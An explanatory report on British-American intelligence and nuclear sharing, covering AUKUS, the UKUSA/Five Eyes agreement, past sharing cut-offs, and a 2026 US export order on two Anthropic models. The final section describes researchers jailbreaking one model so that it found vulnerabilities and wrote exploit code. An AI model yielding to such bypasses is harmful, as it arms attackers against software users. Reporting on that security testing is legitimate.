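When the committee pressed Pitt-Rashid on how even the exchange was, he accepted that more materials and goods flow into Britain than out. Lord Boateng suggested that the Americans subsidise Britain's nuclear defence. Pitt-Rashid agreed, but said that Britain also subsidises theirs to some extent. He accepted that Britain came out ahead overall, though he could not put a figure on the saving. These admissions are more informative than the officials' praise for the programme, because the officials were defending their own work.

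Mutual benefit seems to explain why the United States has never ended the agreement. But it gives Britain less security than the officials imply, because the Americans benefit only as long as Britain continues to do work they value. The cutback of the 1960s, when that work declined, fits this explanation. Britain therefore has to keep paying for laboratories and skilled staff partly to remain worth sharing with, even where American help could replace some of what they do. The NonPro Archive questions whether technical credibility still matters so much and suggests that the agreement now rests mainly on politics. If so, Britain's position would be more comfortable under a friendly administration and harder to predict under an unfriendly one.

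### Sharing submarine secrets with Australia

The most prominent test of the rule on sharing secrets with third countries came with AUKUS, the partnership through which Britain and the United States agreed in 2021 to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Although Australia is a close ally of both and belongs to the Five Eyes, it could not receive the information under the 1958 agreement because it is not a party to it.

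Britain could not solve this by sharing only its own technology, because its naval reactor programme has drawn on American information since the sale of the first submarine plant. The planned AUKUS submarine is a British design, with reactors to be built by Rolls-Royce, but it will also contain a good deal of American technology. A British engineer who explained its propulsion to an Australian colleague would very likely disclose American secrets, which Britain may not do without American authorisation. Before giving that authorisation, the United States must meet the same requirements under its own law as if it were sharing with Australia directly, including a formal agreement for cooperation.

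The three governments therefore made a separate agreement. The first version, signed in 2021, covered only information. A second, published by the UK Government (2024), also allows transfers of equipment and refers to the 1958 agreement. Commodore Paul Carter, a British official on the programme, told the Lords committee that without the 1958 agreement neither the new one nor the submarine project would exist.

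Australia has no nuclear weapons and has promised not to acquire any, so the "substantial progress" test would have barred it from any exchange on warheads. It could receive reactor data because Congress had left that test out of the reactor clause in 1958.

Sharing continued under the third-party rule, but the rule gave the United States control over what Britain could do with a technology that British companies had been developing for more than sixty years. Under a similar rule for AI, an ally that used American training methods to build its own models might need American permission to share the results, even if it had done most of the work itself.

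The governments also limited what Australia would receive. Under the plans Carter described in 2024, the United States would sell it three complete submarines, and the reactors for the later boats would arrive as finished power modules. Australia would learn to operate the reactors safely and dispose of them, with help available from British and American experts, but would have no access to their fuel.

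## The UKUSA agreement and the Five Eyes signals intelligence exchange

Britain could not share American submarine secrets with Australia without a separate agreement. In signals intelligence, by contrast, officials had drawn up terms by the mid-1950s for Australian codebreakers to work directly with the Americans under UKUSA, a British-American pact to which Australia was not a party. Under UKUSA, partners exchange intelligence by default and must give notice or get consent to withhold anything. Britain and the United States settled on this rule after several years of reading enemy messages together.

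### Wartime beginnings

In September 1940 George Strong, an American general visiting London, offered to trade codebreaking information with the British, who were astonished but readily accepted. The U.S. Navy rejected the idea, while the army's chief signal officer urged a complete exchange on German, Italian and Japanese codes. The two services eventually made separate agreements with the British. *This date in history* (2005) dates the navy's, the Holden agreement, to 2 October 1942 and the army's, the BRUSA agreement, to 17 May 1943.

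The BRUSA agreement linked the U.S. Army with the Government Code and Cypher School, the British agency at Bletchley Park that later became GCHQ. According to the text kept by the U.S. War Department (1943), the two sides would share everything they learned about intercepting and solving the codes of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services. The Americans took the main responsibility for Japanese codes and the British for German and Italian ones. Other enemy traffic and the messages of neutral countries were left for later talks.

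An appendix explained the division of labour. Duplicating the work on German machine ciphers made no sense because it needed so many people and each extra person added so much risk. American liaison officers at Bletchley could see every decoded message and choose which ones to send to Washington. An American team at Bletchley would also learn to solve the ciphers, on machines the British supplied.

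Strong, who by then ran army intelligence, signed the agreement for the United States. He told his superiors that it would give Americans "the experience required for achieving independence in this field". The Americans continued sharing after they had gained that experience.

The head of the British agency had the final say on security questions and on what went to commanders in the field. British and American recipients followed British rules for Ultra, the intelligence that came from the most difficult enemy ciphers. They had to burn Ultra messages as soon as they had acted on them. They could attack a ship or land target revealed by Ultra only if reconnaissance had also gone out, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. BRUSA required common methods at every level because a leak anywhere could lose the source in every theatre of war.

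### The agreement of March 1946

UKUSA replaced the separate service deals with a single agreement. Four months before the signing, officials from both countries approved a draft, the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945). When British and American officials revised the pact in 1956, they changed its main clauses as little as they could, according to a covering note from LSIB, the British board.

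The new agreement reached well beyond wartime enemies. It covered the communications of any foreign government, armed force, political party or agency, and of people acting for them. "Foreign" meant every country outside the United States and the British Commonwealth and Empire, so it included friendly governments such as France. The two sides agreed to exchange the products of six kinds of work:

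1. Collecting traffic, which means intercepting messages.
2. Acquiring communication documents and equipment, such as codebooks and cipher machines.
3. Traffic analysis, which studies who sends messages to whom, and when, without needing to read them.
4. Cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes and ciphers.
5. Decrypting and translating messages.
6. Acquiring information about how foreign communications services are organised, and about their procedures and equipment.

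The parties exchanged these products without restriction unless one asked to exclude something and the other agreed. If American codebreakers started reading a foreign government's telegrams, for example, they needed British permission to withhold them from Britain. Under the nuclear agreements, by contrast, officials needed authority to share information.

The rule on methods and techniques was looser. Either party could withhold information about them when its "special interests" required it, as long as it notified the other. The notice had to describe the information well enough to convey its significance, but the withholding party decided how much description was enough. The agreement gives no reason for the looser rule, but one likely reason is that a technique for breaking a foreign cipher may also work against a partner's.

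Both rules depended on the agencies' honesty. An agency could keep a success secret without asking anyone, simply by never mentioning it, and neither text provides for inspections or penalties. The best check was probably the partner's staff working inside the agency.

A clause in the appendices covered inventions that an agency used but did not own. An agency receiving a method or device might have to pay royalties even if the agency sharing it could use it free of charge. This let the governments share a technique without giving away the owner's rights.

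### Third parties, security and trade

Like the Quebec Agreement, UKUSA went further than the usual third-party rule. Each government needed the other's agreement before dealing with a third party on communications intelligence, even if it used only its own material. If the United States wanted to trade intercepts with Norway, for example, it first had to ask Britain. Once Britain agreed, the Americans could choose their own channels and keep them secret, but they had to make the results available to Britain.

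The governments also promised not to tell third parties that the agreement existed. According to History News Network's *Details of secret US-UK 'spying pact' released*, they began to acknowledge it only a few years before they published the documents in 2010.

The British board could make signals arrangements with an American authority only through the American board or with its approval, and the American board faced the same restriction with British authorities. After the quarrel of 1940 and the separate wartime deals, this rule stopped the British from dealing with the U.S. Army and Navy separately and gave each government one body to hold responsible.

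The 1945 draft called for "identical" security regulations in both countries. The British had proposed a set, but the Americans had yet to obtain and copy it when they approved the draft, according to the minutes of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945). The requirement later became more practical. Under NSA's *Principles of Security and Dissemination* (1953), each department could word its regulations to suit its own needs, but had to treat the common standards as a minimum. The two boards also labeled the material with common codewords, and either could require a new one.

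The commercial clause barred both countries from giving the intelligence to anyone, including government agencies and companies, who would exploit it for commercial purposes, unless the other country consented in each case. Neither country could therefore use shared intercepts to help its own exporters without the other's consent.

### How the other three came in

In 1945 the negotiators treated the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth, as neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. Any Dominion agency that took part had to accept the rules on third parties, security and commercial use. Among the Dominions, Canada had a better position than Australia and New Zealand.

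| | Canada | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| American dealings with its agencies | After hearing the British board's views | Only through the British board, or with its approval |
| Who could approve its recipients of intelligence | Either board | The British board |
| Its signals agency in the mid-1950s | A national one in Ottawa | A joint one with Britain in Melbourne |

Australia and New Zealand joined in 1956, eight years after Canada, and much of the change was in the agreement's appendices. A conference in Melbourne in September 1953 prepared for full Australian participation, and the appendices that followed named Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the only "UKUSA-collaborating" Commonwealth countries. Britain, which had previously needed only to keep the Americans informed about its arrangements with the Dominions, now had to ask for American views before starting an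 arrangement with any other Commonwealth country, such as India.

The appendices also let the NSA work directly with the Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne. The branch came under the Australian defence department, but it had British, Australian and New Zealand staff, and GCHQ controlled technical matters. The NSA decided which of the branch's tasks fell within the collaboration. The two agencies would exchange raw material, technical material and finished intelligence for those tasks. The NSA also posted liaison officers to Melbourne.

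This still fell short of what Britain and the United States gave each other. Neither could pass the other's intelligence to one of the three without consent. The three would receive only technical material that the head of GCHQ or the NSA judged "relevant" to their tasks. The civil liberties group Statewatch says in *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time* that the three have always been junior partners, and the terms of the 1950s support that description for those years.

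### Why the exchange is hard to unpick

Every member had useful locations to offer. Radio interception often depends on being near the transmitter, and Britain and the Commonwealth countries had sites all over the world. Statewatch points to the British station on Cyprus, which covers the Middle East. The one in Hong Kong was reportedly especially useful to the NSA during the Vietnam War. The United States could not have replaced such sites by spending more at home, because it needed another government's permission to use the land.

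The UKUSA documents describe a less formal arrangement than the common account, in which the partners divided the world between them. In an appendix revised in 1955, the agencies rejected allocating major tasks as a main principle, calling it "undesirable and impracticable". Instead, they would exchange proposals for avoiding duplication and settle new tasks by mutual arrangement. Each remained free to pursue any target that mattered to its own country. But the agencies continued to exchange raw traffic, so one could leave a target to its partner and still receive the messages. If the exchange stopped, that agency would need new interception sites, linguists and codebreakers for every target it had left to someone else.

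The appendices also required dedicated communication links between the agencies and their outlying stations, and common ciphers to protect the traffic on them. In war, the two countries could merge selected organisations or send working groups into each other's agencies. The National Archives, which holds the British files, lists another appendix on relocating American and British interception units in an emergency. Censors have removed nearly all of that appendix's text from the released copies.

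Each country kept a senior liaison officer in the other, who normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the partner's agencies that produced communications intelligence, except areas holding material outside the exchange. Codebreaking specialists could also work in the partner's units, and the appendices encouraged short visits for particular problems. A government that ended the exchange would have to remove people from jobs that its own agency might depend on.

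Joint bases make separation even harder. At Pine Gap in central Australia, Americans and Australians run a ground station for American intelligence satellites. If the two countries separated, the United States would need time and another suitable site to replace the station, and Australia would keep the base but lose the use of the satellites, which the United States owns.

The two agencies can also change their working arrangements without reopening the agreement. The boards had new appendices by 1948, and NSA's *Tabular Comparison of 1946 and 1948 Appendices* compares them with the old ones paragraph by paragraph. In 1956 officials proposed leaving technical matters entirely to the directors of GCHQ and the NSA, who would go on settling them by letters and signals. The officials warned against making this process too formal. This flexibility let the people doing the work adapt to new equipment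 and targets, but it also gave elected politicians little reason to look at the details.

### What a partner cannot count on

The partners exchange intelligence by default, but they have never shared everything with every partner. American agencies mark some documents NOFORN, which bars foreign nationals from seeing them, and Britain marks some "UK Eyes Only". Other documents list the countries that may receive them. For example, the American deputy liaison officer in London wrote an NSA newsletter article in 2006 for the partnership's sixtieth anniversary. The article, reproduced in The Intercept's *The UKUSA SIGINT Relationship* (2019), has a heading that allows release to all Five Eyes countries.

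Such markings don't necessarily break the agreement, which covers communications intelligence, not everything an intelligence agency produces. The parties can also agree on exclusions. But outsiders can't tell whether an agency requested each exclusion properly, because the requests are secret too.

The contributions are also very unequal. The United States has by far the largest budget and the satellites, while Statewatch put GCHQ's staff at only 5,500 in 2010. Budget comparisons can mislead, though, because a small agency with a station in the right place may supply something the NSA cannot get for itself. New Zealand would probably find it much harder to replace American intelligence than the United States would to replace New Zealand's, so it has less bargaining power even when both benefit.

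No partner can enforce its right to receive material. The agreement set up no court or arbiter, and either side could end it on notice, with no minimum notice period. The terms for Melbourne were weaker still, since in special circumstances the NSA or the Australian branch could withhold material without the other's consent. Later governments used this kind of freedom during political disputes.

The main agreement also protects the partners' own citizens less clearly than people often assume. Neither the 1945 draft nor the main text of the 1956 redraft contains a promise not to spy on one another, although Newsday describes the pact as such a deal. Both texts exclude the partners' communications from the definition of "foreign", which keeps those communications out of the exchange but does not forbid anyone to intercept them. Any promise not to spy must rest on other documents or on custom,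 and governments can change either in secret.

According to a leaked NSA memo reported by Channel 4 (2013), Britain agreed in 2004 that the NSA could analyse British landline numbers that turned up in its collection instead of having to delete them. By 2007 Britain had also let the agency use other information it had picked up on innocent British people while spying on its targets.

### Betrayals and leaks

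The exchange has survived serious breaches by people from at least three of the five countries. Geoffrey Prime, a linguist at GCHQ, passed secrets to the Soviet Union over about 14 years. Police, rather than British security, uncovered his spying in 1982 while investigating his attacks on young girls. A court sentenced him to 38 years in prison, 35 of them for espionage.

The case damaged American confidence in GCHQ, which held American secrets as well as British ones. After an inquiry into the case, the Security Commission recommended a trial of the polygraph, which the NSA already used on its own staff. The government planned the trial but later dropped it. The publicity also led the government to officially acknowledge GCHQ's intelligence role.

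Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold secrets to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in January 2012. At his post in Halifax he had access to material from the other partners, so his spying exposed their secrets as well as Canada's. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Canada had to reassure its allies and tighten its security, but it stayed in the exchange.

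In 2013 Edward Snowden, an American contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a huge collection of files, including many from GCHQ. Unlike Prime and Delisle, who had told a hostile government what the partners knew, Snowden told the public how the partners collected intelligence. This raised the question of whether the collection was legal.

President Obama extended some privacy protections to foreigners in 2014, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled in February 2015 that the rules under which GCHQ received data from two NSA programmes had been unlawful until December 2014, because the public had known too little about the safeguards. The government had disclosed more about the safeguards during the case, and the tribunal held that this was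 enough for the sharing to continue lawfully.

The partners responded to these breaches with tighter security or clearer rules, probably in part because they depended on each other. Cutting off Britain in 1982 or Canada in 2012 would not have recovered any secrets, and the other partners would have lost part of their own coverage. After Snowden, it was also harder for the United States to treat a leak as proof that a partner could not be trusted.

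## When Five Eyes partners withheld intelligence

Spies and leaks damaged the exchange without stopping it. Five Eyes governments have also withheld intelligence from each other, mostly because of policy disputes rather than doubts about a partner's security. In the publicly known cases, they usually cut off one subject or channel and kept sharing the rest.

### Kissinger and Britain, 1973

In April 1973, soon after Britain joined the European Economic Community (EEC), President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, proposed a joint American-European declaration of principles. He wanted it to link trade and monetary issues to defence. According to Robb's *A Strained Partnership?*, senior British officials let him think that Britain would draft it privately with the Americans, although the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted to work through the EEC. In July Heath told Nixon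 that Britain would share the records of their bilateral talks with the other EEC members, but would not show the Americans what the Europeans said among themselves.

Kissinger demanded the European records from Burke Trend, the British cabinet secretary, and threatened "major consequences". The British handed them over but said they would do so only once. On 9 August Kissinger told Nixon that he was cutting Britain off from "intelligence special information they are getting here", according to the U.S. State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President's Assistant*. He did not want to give the British information they could "market in Europe". He wanted to frighten them, and called it a phase in which "we just have to show our teeth". Nixon thought it was "a passing thing".

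Kissinger had the agency heads cut intelligence sharing with Britain so that the cut would not come from the White House, and he presented it as a review of all liaison relationships. The UKUSA agreement required the United States to get British consent before withholding signals material, but Britain could not enforce this.

It is unclear how much cooperation stopped. Air Mail's *The Real Special Relationship* says Kissinger ordered the CIA and other agencies to halt cooperation, and GCHQ's new director, Bill Bonsall, flew to Washington amid panic in London. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee met four times in August and September to discuss the American action. But Robb says the surviving sources do not make clear which areas the Americans closed. *A Most Divisive Year*, a thesis on the US-UK relationship in 1973, concludes that cooperation between the two bureaucracies "continued unabated".

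The transcript is good evidence of what Kissinger ordered but not of what the agencies did. The alarm in London suggests that some sharing stopped, probably of the special material that British officials received in Washington. The daily flow of intercepts probably continued, since the NSA would have lost British intercepts if it had ended.

Kissinger also applied pressure outside intelligence. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, postponed a meeting on upgrading Britain's Polaris missiles, and Kissinger told the Treasury to stop giving the British special information about monetary talks. By early September Heath had promised close bilateral contact, and a British diplomat was briefing the Americans on the EEC's plans. Britain also dropped its policy of giving the other members full records, but it still refused to link economic and security matters in the declaration, the concession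 Kissinger wanted most.

Kissinger temporarily suspended intelligence cooperation a second time after the Arab-Israeli war that October. Heath, who wanted to stay neutral to protect Britain's oil supplies, had refused to let American reconnaissance aircraft use British bases in Cyprus because he suspected that the Americans would give the results to Israel. He had also publicly criticised an American nuclear alert. Kissinger suspended cooperation a third time around the end of November, after Britain had backed an EEC statement on the terms of a peace settlement.

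Before the third suspension, Kissinger asked for a paper on ways to put pressure on Britain, which the U.S. State Department's *United Kingdom, 1973–1976* dates to late October. According to Robb, the paper advised against long-term punishment because it would only damage American interests, so Kissinger chose a short one. Since each new order implies that the previous suspension was over, the first had presumably ended by late October, at most eleven weeks after it began, and the second within about five weeks. On 17 January 1974 Nixon told the British ambassador that he had approved American help with the Polaris upgrade.

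Heath had meanwhile restricted American spy flights from Britain and Cyprus. The University of Warwick, drawing on the intelligence historian Richard Aldrich's work, describes the restrictions as retaliation for the August cut and says the quarrel over flights lasted until the summer of 1974. Robb puts more weight on oil and neutrality. Heath may have had both motives. Either way, the restrictions gave Britain leverage because the United States needed the bases.

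### New Zealand and the nuclear ship ban

The longest interruption began in 1985. New Zealand's Labour government, elected the previous year, had banned nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed ships from its ports. The U.S. Navy never confirmed or denied that a ship carried nuclear weapons, so in practice the ban kept out all its ships, as the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* explains. In February 1985 New Zealand turned away the USS *Buchanan*, an ageing destroyer that the Americans had hoped would be admitted because it was unlikely to be carrying nuclear weapons.

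NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ* reports that Washington cut "visible intelligence and military ties" within days of the refusal. In September 1986 Washington also suspended its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the two countries' defence treaty with Australia, and called New Zealand "a friend, but not an ally", according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history.

Accounts differ on how much intelligence New Zealand lost. The Wilson Center says the United States ceased intelligence sharing. *US Signals Thaw In 20-Year Military Standoff With New Zealand*, a 2005 news agency report on DefenceTalk, says Washington had withheld military and intelligence cooperation since 1985, with exceptions. But *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, from the government encyclopedia Te Ara, says the country's signals agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau, continued to work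 within the Five Eyes network. The agency opened a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989.

These accounts may describe different kinds of intelligence. NZHistory mentions only "visible" ties. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, which argued for keeping up the pressure, says the United States withdrew from *military* intelligence-sharing agreements. Washington could have ended those agreements publicly while largely continuing the secret signals work.

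A complete break in signals cooperation seems unlikely, because New Zealand would have had less reason to open another station, at Waihopai, if its partners had stopped exchanging material with it. But Washington could have reduced the intelligence it gave New Zealand in return without expelling the country from the network, and the public accounts don't establish whether it did.

The freeze did not persuade New Zealand to drop its ban, which went on to have strong support from both main parties. But it may have weakened New Zealand's forces, which the Heritage Foundation thought had become less capable without American intelligence and training. In August 2005 the Americans let New Zealand join a military exercise off Singapore but would not say whether this meant a wider thaw.

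The freeze may have been meant mainly to influence Australia and Japan, however. A speaker quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear-free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* says that the Americans were really worried about those two countries, and that cutting military ties with New Zealand was enough to warn both against following its example. If so, Washington had a reason to keep up the freeze even after it was clear New Zealand would not give in.

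### The Huawei threat

In 2019 and early 2020 the Trump administration tried to keep Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, out of its allies' 5G mobile networks, saying China could use the company's equipment to spy. It threatened to cut intelligence sharing with allies that did not block Huawei, most notably Britain and Germany, according to Mobile World Live.

Britain decided on 28 January 2020 to give Huawei a limited role anyway, PBS (2020) reported. Donald Trump berated Boris Johnson, the prime minister, by phone. But on 14 February Robert Blair, Trump's envoy for telecommunications, said the decision would not change American policy on sharing intelligence with Britain, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Drops Threat to Curb U.K. Intelligence Access on Huawei* (2020). Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, had earlier said only that the American response would depend on how Britain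 carried out its plan.

Chatham House's *Britain Walks Post-Brexit Tightrope With Huawei Decision* (2020) called the muted American reaction surprising after the strong threats that preceded it. One likely explanation is that cutting intelligence sharing would also have deprived the United States of British intelligence, without removing Huawei's equipment.

Britain reversed its decision that July and ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American export controls put the company's chip supply in doubt. The United States achieved its aim by restricting Huawei, without withholding anything from Britain.

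### Ukraine and the negotiations with Russia

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025, which also affected Five Eyes countries, although Ukraine is not a member. Trump suspended military aid on 3 March after a contentious meeting with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. Two days later, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. He attributed both measures to Trump's doubts about Zelensky's commitment to peace, according to Rickleton (2025) in *US Hits Pause On Intelligence-Sharing With Ukraine*.

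For three years, American intelligence had warned Ukraine of Russian attacks, giving it time to activate air defences and move important equipment. Just Security called the loss of this intelligence, even temporarily, the most serious consequence of the pause. It was unclear at the time whether some warnings were still getting through.

Under the third-party rule, the United States could also stop its allies from passing American intelligence to Ukraine. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reported that Washington had formally blocked them from doing so, but two officials expected several countries to keep passing relevant intelligence to Kyiv anyway. *US bans intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (Balachuk and Bondarieva, 2025) relays a Daily Mail claim that British intelligence and military agencies had received a direct order not to share American intelligence. The tabloid's claim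 is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the Financial Times report.

Britain could still give Ukraine any intelligence it had collected alone. Separating this from American material is difficult, because a warning of an attack may rest on both an American satellite image and a British intercept. After years of close exchange, a partner may have few assessments based entirely on its own intelligence.

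*Trump Administration Also Pauses Flow of Intelligence to Ukraine* (2025) reported that officials were already suggesting on 5 March that the suspension might be short. The United States ended the roughly week-long pause on 11 March, after Ukraine said it was open to a 30-day ceasefire, according to Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine*.

Later that year the United States reportedly withheld intelligence from its Five Eyes partners directly. On 20 July Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, signed a directive classifying all information about the Russia-Ukraine peace talks as NOFORN, which barred the other four countries from seeing it. CBS News reported this a month later, citing unnamed intelligence officials. The order did not cover operational military intelligence, including what the United States gave Ukraine's forces, according to Meduza's *U.S.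 stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025).

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US reportedly halts intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* (2025) reports that the directive also limited sharing between American agencies. That makes secrecy a more likely motive than punishment, since an order meant to punish allies would not need to limit what American agencies share with each other. Whatever the motive, allies could still learn about the fighting from the Americans, but not about talks that might decide how it ended.

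### Britain and the Caribbean boat strikes

Britain has territories in the Caribbean and for years gave the United States intelligence on boats suspected of carrying drugs, so that the U.S. Coast Guard could intercept them. In 2025 the American military began destroying such boats and killing the people aboard. Britain then stopped sharing this intelligence because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit, according to the CNN report *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025).

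The suspension covered a single channel. Britain stopped passing drug-trafficking intelligence from its Caribbean territories to a Pentagon task force, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. When CNN reported the suspension on 11 November, it had already lasted more than a month, and the United States had acknowledged 19 strikes, which had killed 76 people.

Neither government confirmed CNN's report. Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* says that Downing Street did not deny it. The Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025) quotes a British spokesperson who declined to discuss intelligence and called the United States "our closest ally on security and intelligence". Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, dismissed the report as false. The British response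 fits a real suspension better than an invented one, since London could have ended an embarrassing story about its closest ally by denying it.

Canada tried to restrict how the Americans used its intelligence without cutting off the supply. It planned to keep helping the Coast Guard but told the Americans not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats for deadly strikes, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*. Canada had to trust the Americans to keep the two uses separate. Britain's suspension did not depend on that trust, but it also deprived the Coast Guard of information it could have used lawfully.

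Partners outside the Five Eyes were pulling back too. In a letter to Gabbard, two members of Congress, Himes and Castro (2025), cited an order by Colombia's president suspending his security forces' communications with American agencies until the strikes stopped. They also cited a rare public statement by the heads of the Dutch intelligence services, who said they had reduced what they shared with the United States, including on Russia. The head of the domestic service spoke of the need to watch for politicised intelligence and human rights violations.

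A legal argument underlies the British position. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* treats ending such support as a duty under international law, not only a political choice. A government that accepts this reasoning may have to stop sharing even if it highly values the partnership.

### Why most interruptions were narrow

Governments rarely cut off all intelligence sharing, partly because the partners' agencies depend on each other. A complete halt hurts the country that orders it, as Kissinger's officials warned him in 1973. Withholding intelligence on one subject is also easier than dismantling a joint operation. An official can restrict every document about a negotiation with one directive, but closing a shared station like Pine Gap would take much longer.

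Narrow interruptions are probably more common than the public record suggests. Outsiders learn about interruptions from leaks, old files and public quarrels, so a small restriction that both agencies keep quiet about may never come to light. A complete and lasting break between two partners would be much harder to hide, so its absence from the record is better evidence that it has not happened.

Most of the interruptions with a known ending were short, but New Zealand's experience shows that the length depends on the dispute. Ukraine could satisfy Washington by accepting the idea of a ceasefire, whereas New Zealand would have had to give up a popular law, and the United States could manage without New Zealand's full cooperation for decades. Even a brief interruption can do lasting harm, because intelligence about an imminent attack is useless if it arrives a week late.

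Britain lost American intelligence in 1973 and withheld its own in 2025, but the purposes were different. Kissinger wanted to change British policy, so his suspensions could succeed only if Heath gave way. In the Caribbean, Britain wanted to avoid taking part in the strikes, which it achieved as soon as it stopped sending intelligence, even though the strikes continued.

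## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order lasted 18 days and made no exception for Britain, the rest of the Five Eyes or any other ally. It was much broader than most of the intelligence cut-offs, which affected one partner or one subject.

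### Three days after the launch

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

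Anthropic had already given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries through the programme, according to a company statement cited in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. The organisations included health, power, water and communications bodies, which used it to scan their own systems for weaknesses.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond, Key writes in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use them. Its other models stayed available.

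City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that the original intention was to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them, not to target Britain or Europe. If so, the nationality rule was an indirect way to recall a product. The United States has no comprehensive federal law regulating AI, as Council on Foreign Relations president Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, so export control was probably the quickest power available to officials.

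### How export control reached users and staff

The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that particular transactions now require a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for it. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

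The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists such releases among the transactions the letter covered. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic could therefore need a licence to use a model she had helped to build.

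The rule could also apply to automated systems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), written for the law firm's business clients, warns about software that sends requests to a model in the background. A company might break the rule if its sales platform passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5, even if the employee never logged in to the model.

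The letter left a narrow way for allies to get access. Anthropic could apply for individual licences through a government website, and Commerce could have granted one for a British bank, for example. But the letter created no category for allied governments or companies. It was to remain in force until Commerce issued another letter.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A rule issued in January 2025 covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The letter also treated hosted access as an export, so answering a question typed in London counted as sending technology abroad. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that letting people use software remotely was not an export if they did not receive the technology or source code behind it. Congress was considering a bill to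 give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

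### The reported flaw and Anthropic's reply

Officials worried that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, to reach the cyber abilities of the underlying model. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that both Amazon executives and NSA reviewers raised concerns about jailbreaks.

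Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. It reported that other models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models. If these results are right, the order did little to keep these abilities from China, because a Chinese model already had them.

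Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it had outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, later more than 100, signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that researchers at the department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government's letter of 12 June gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of it.

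Anthropic's tests addressed the Amazon report better than the broader worry about jailbreaks. The company had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who took this seriously could reasonably have wanted more protection before hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, though it is harder to see why that protection should depend on a user's nationality.

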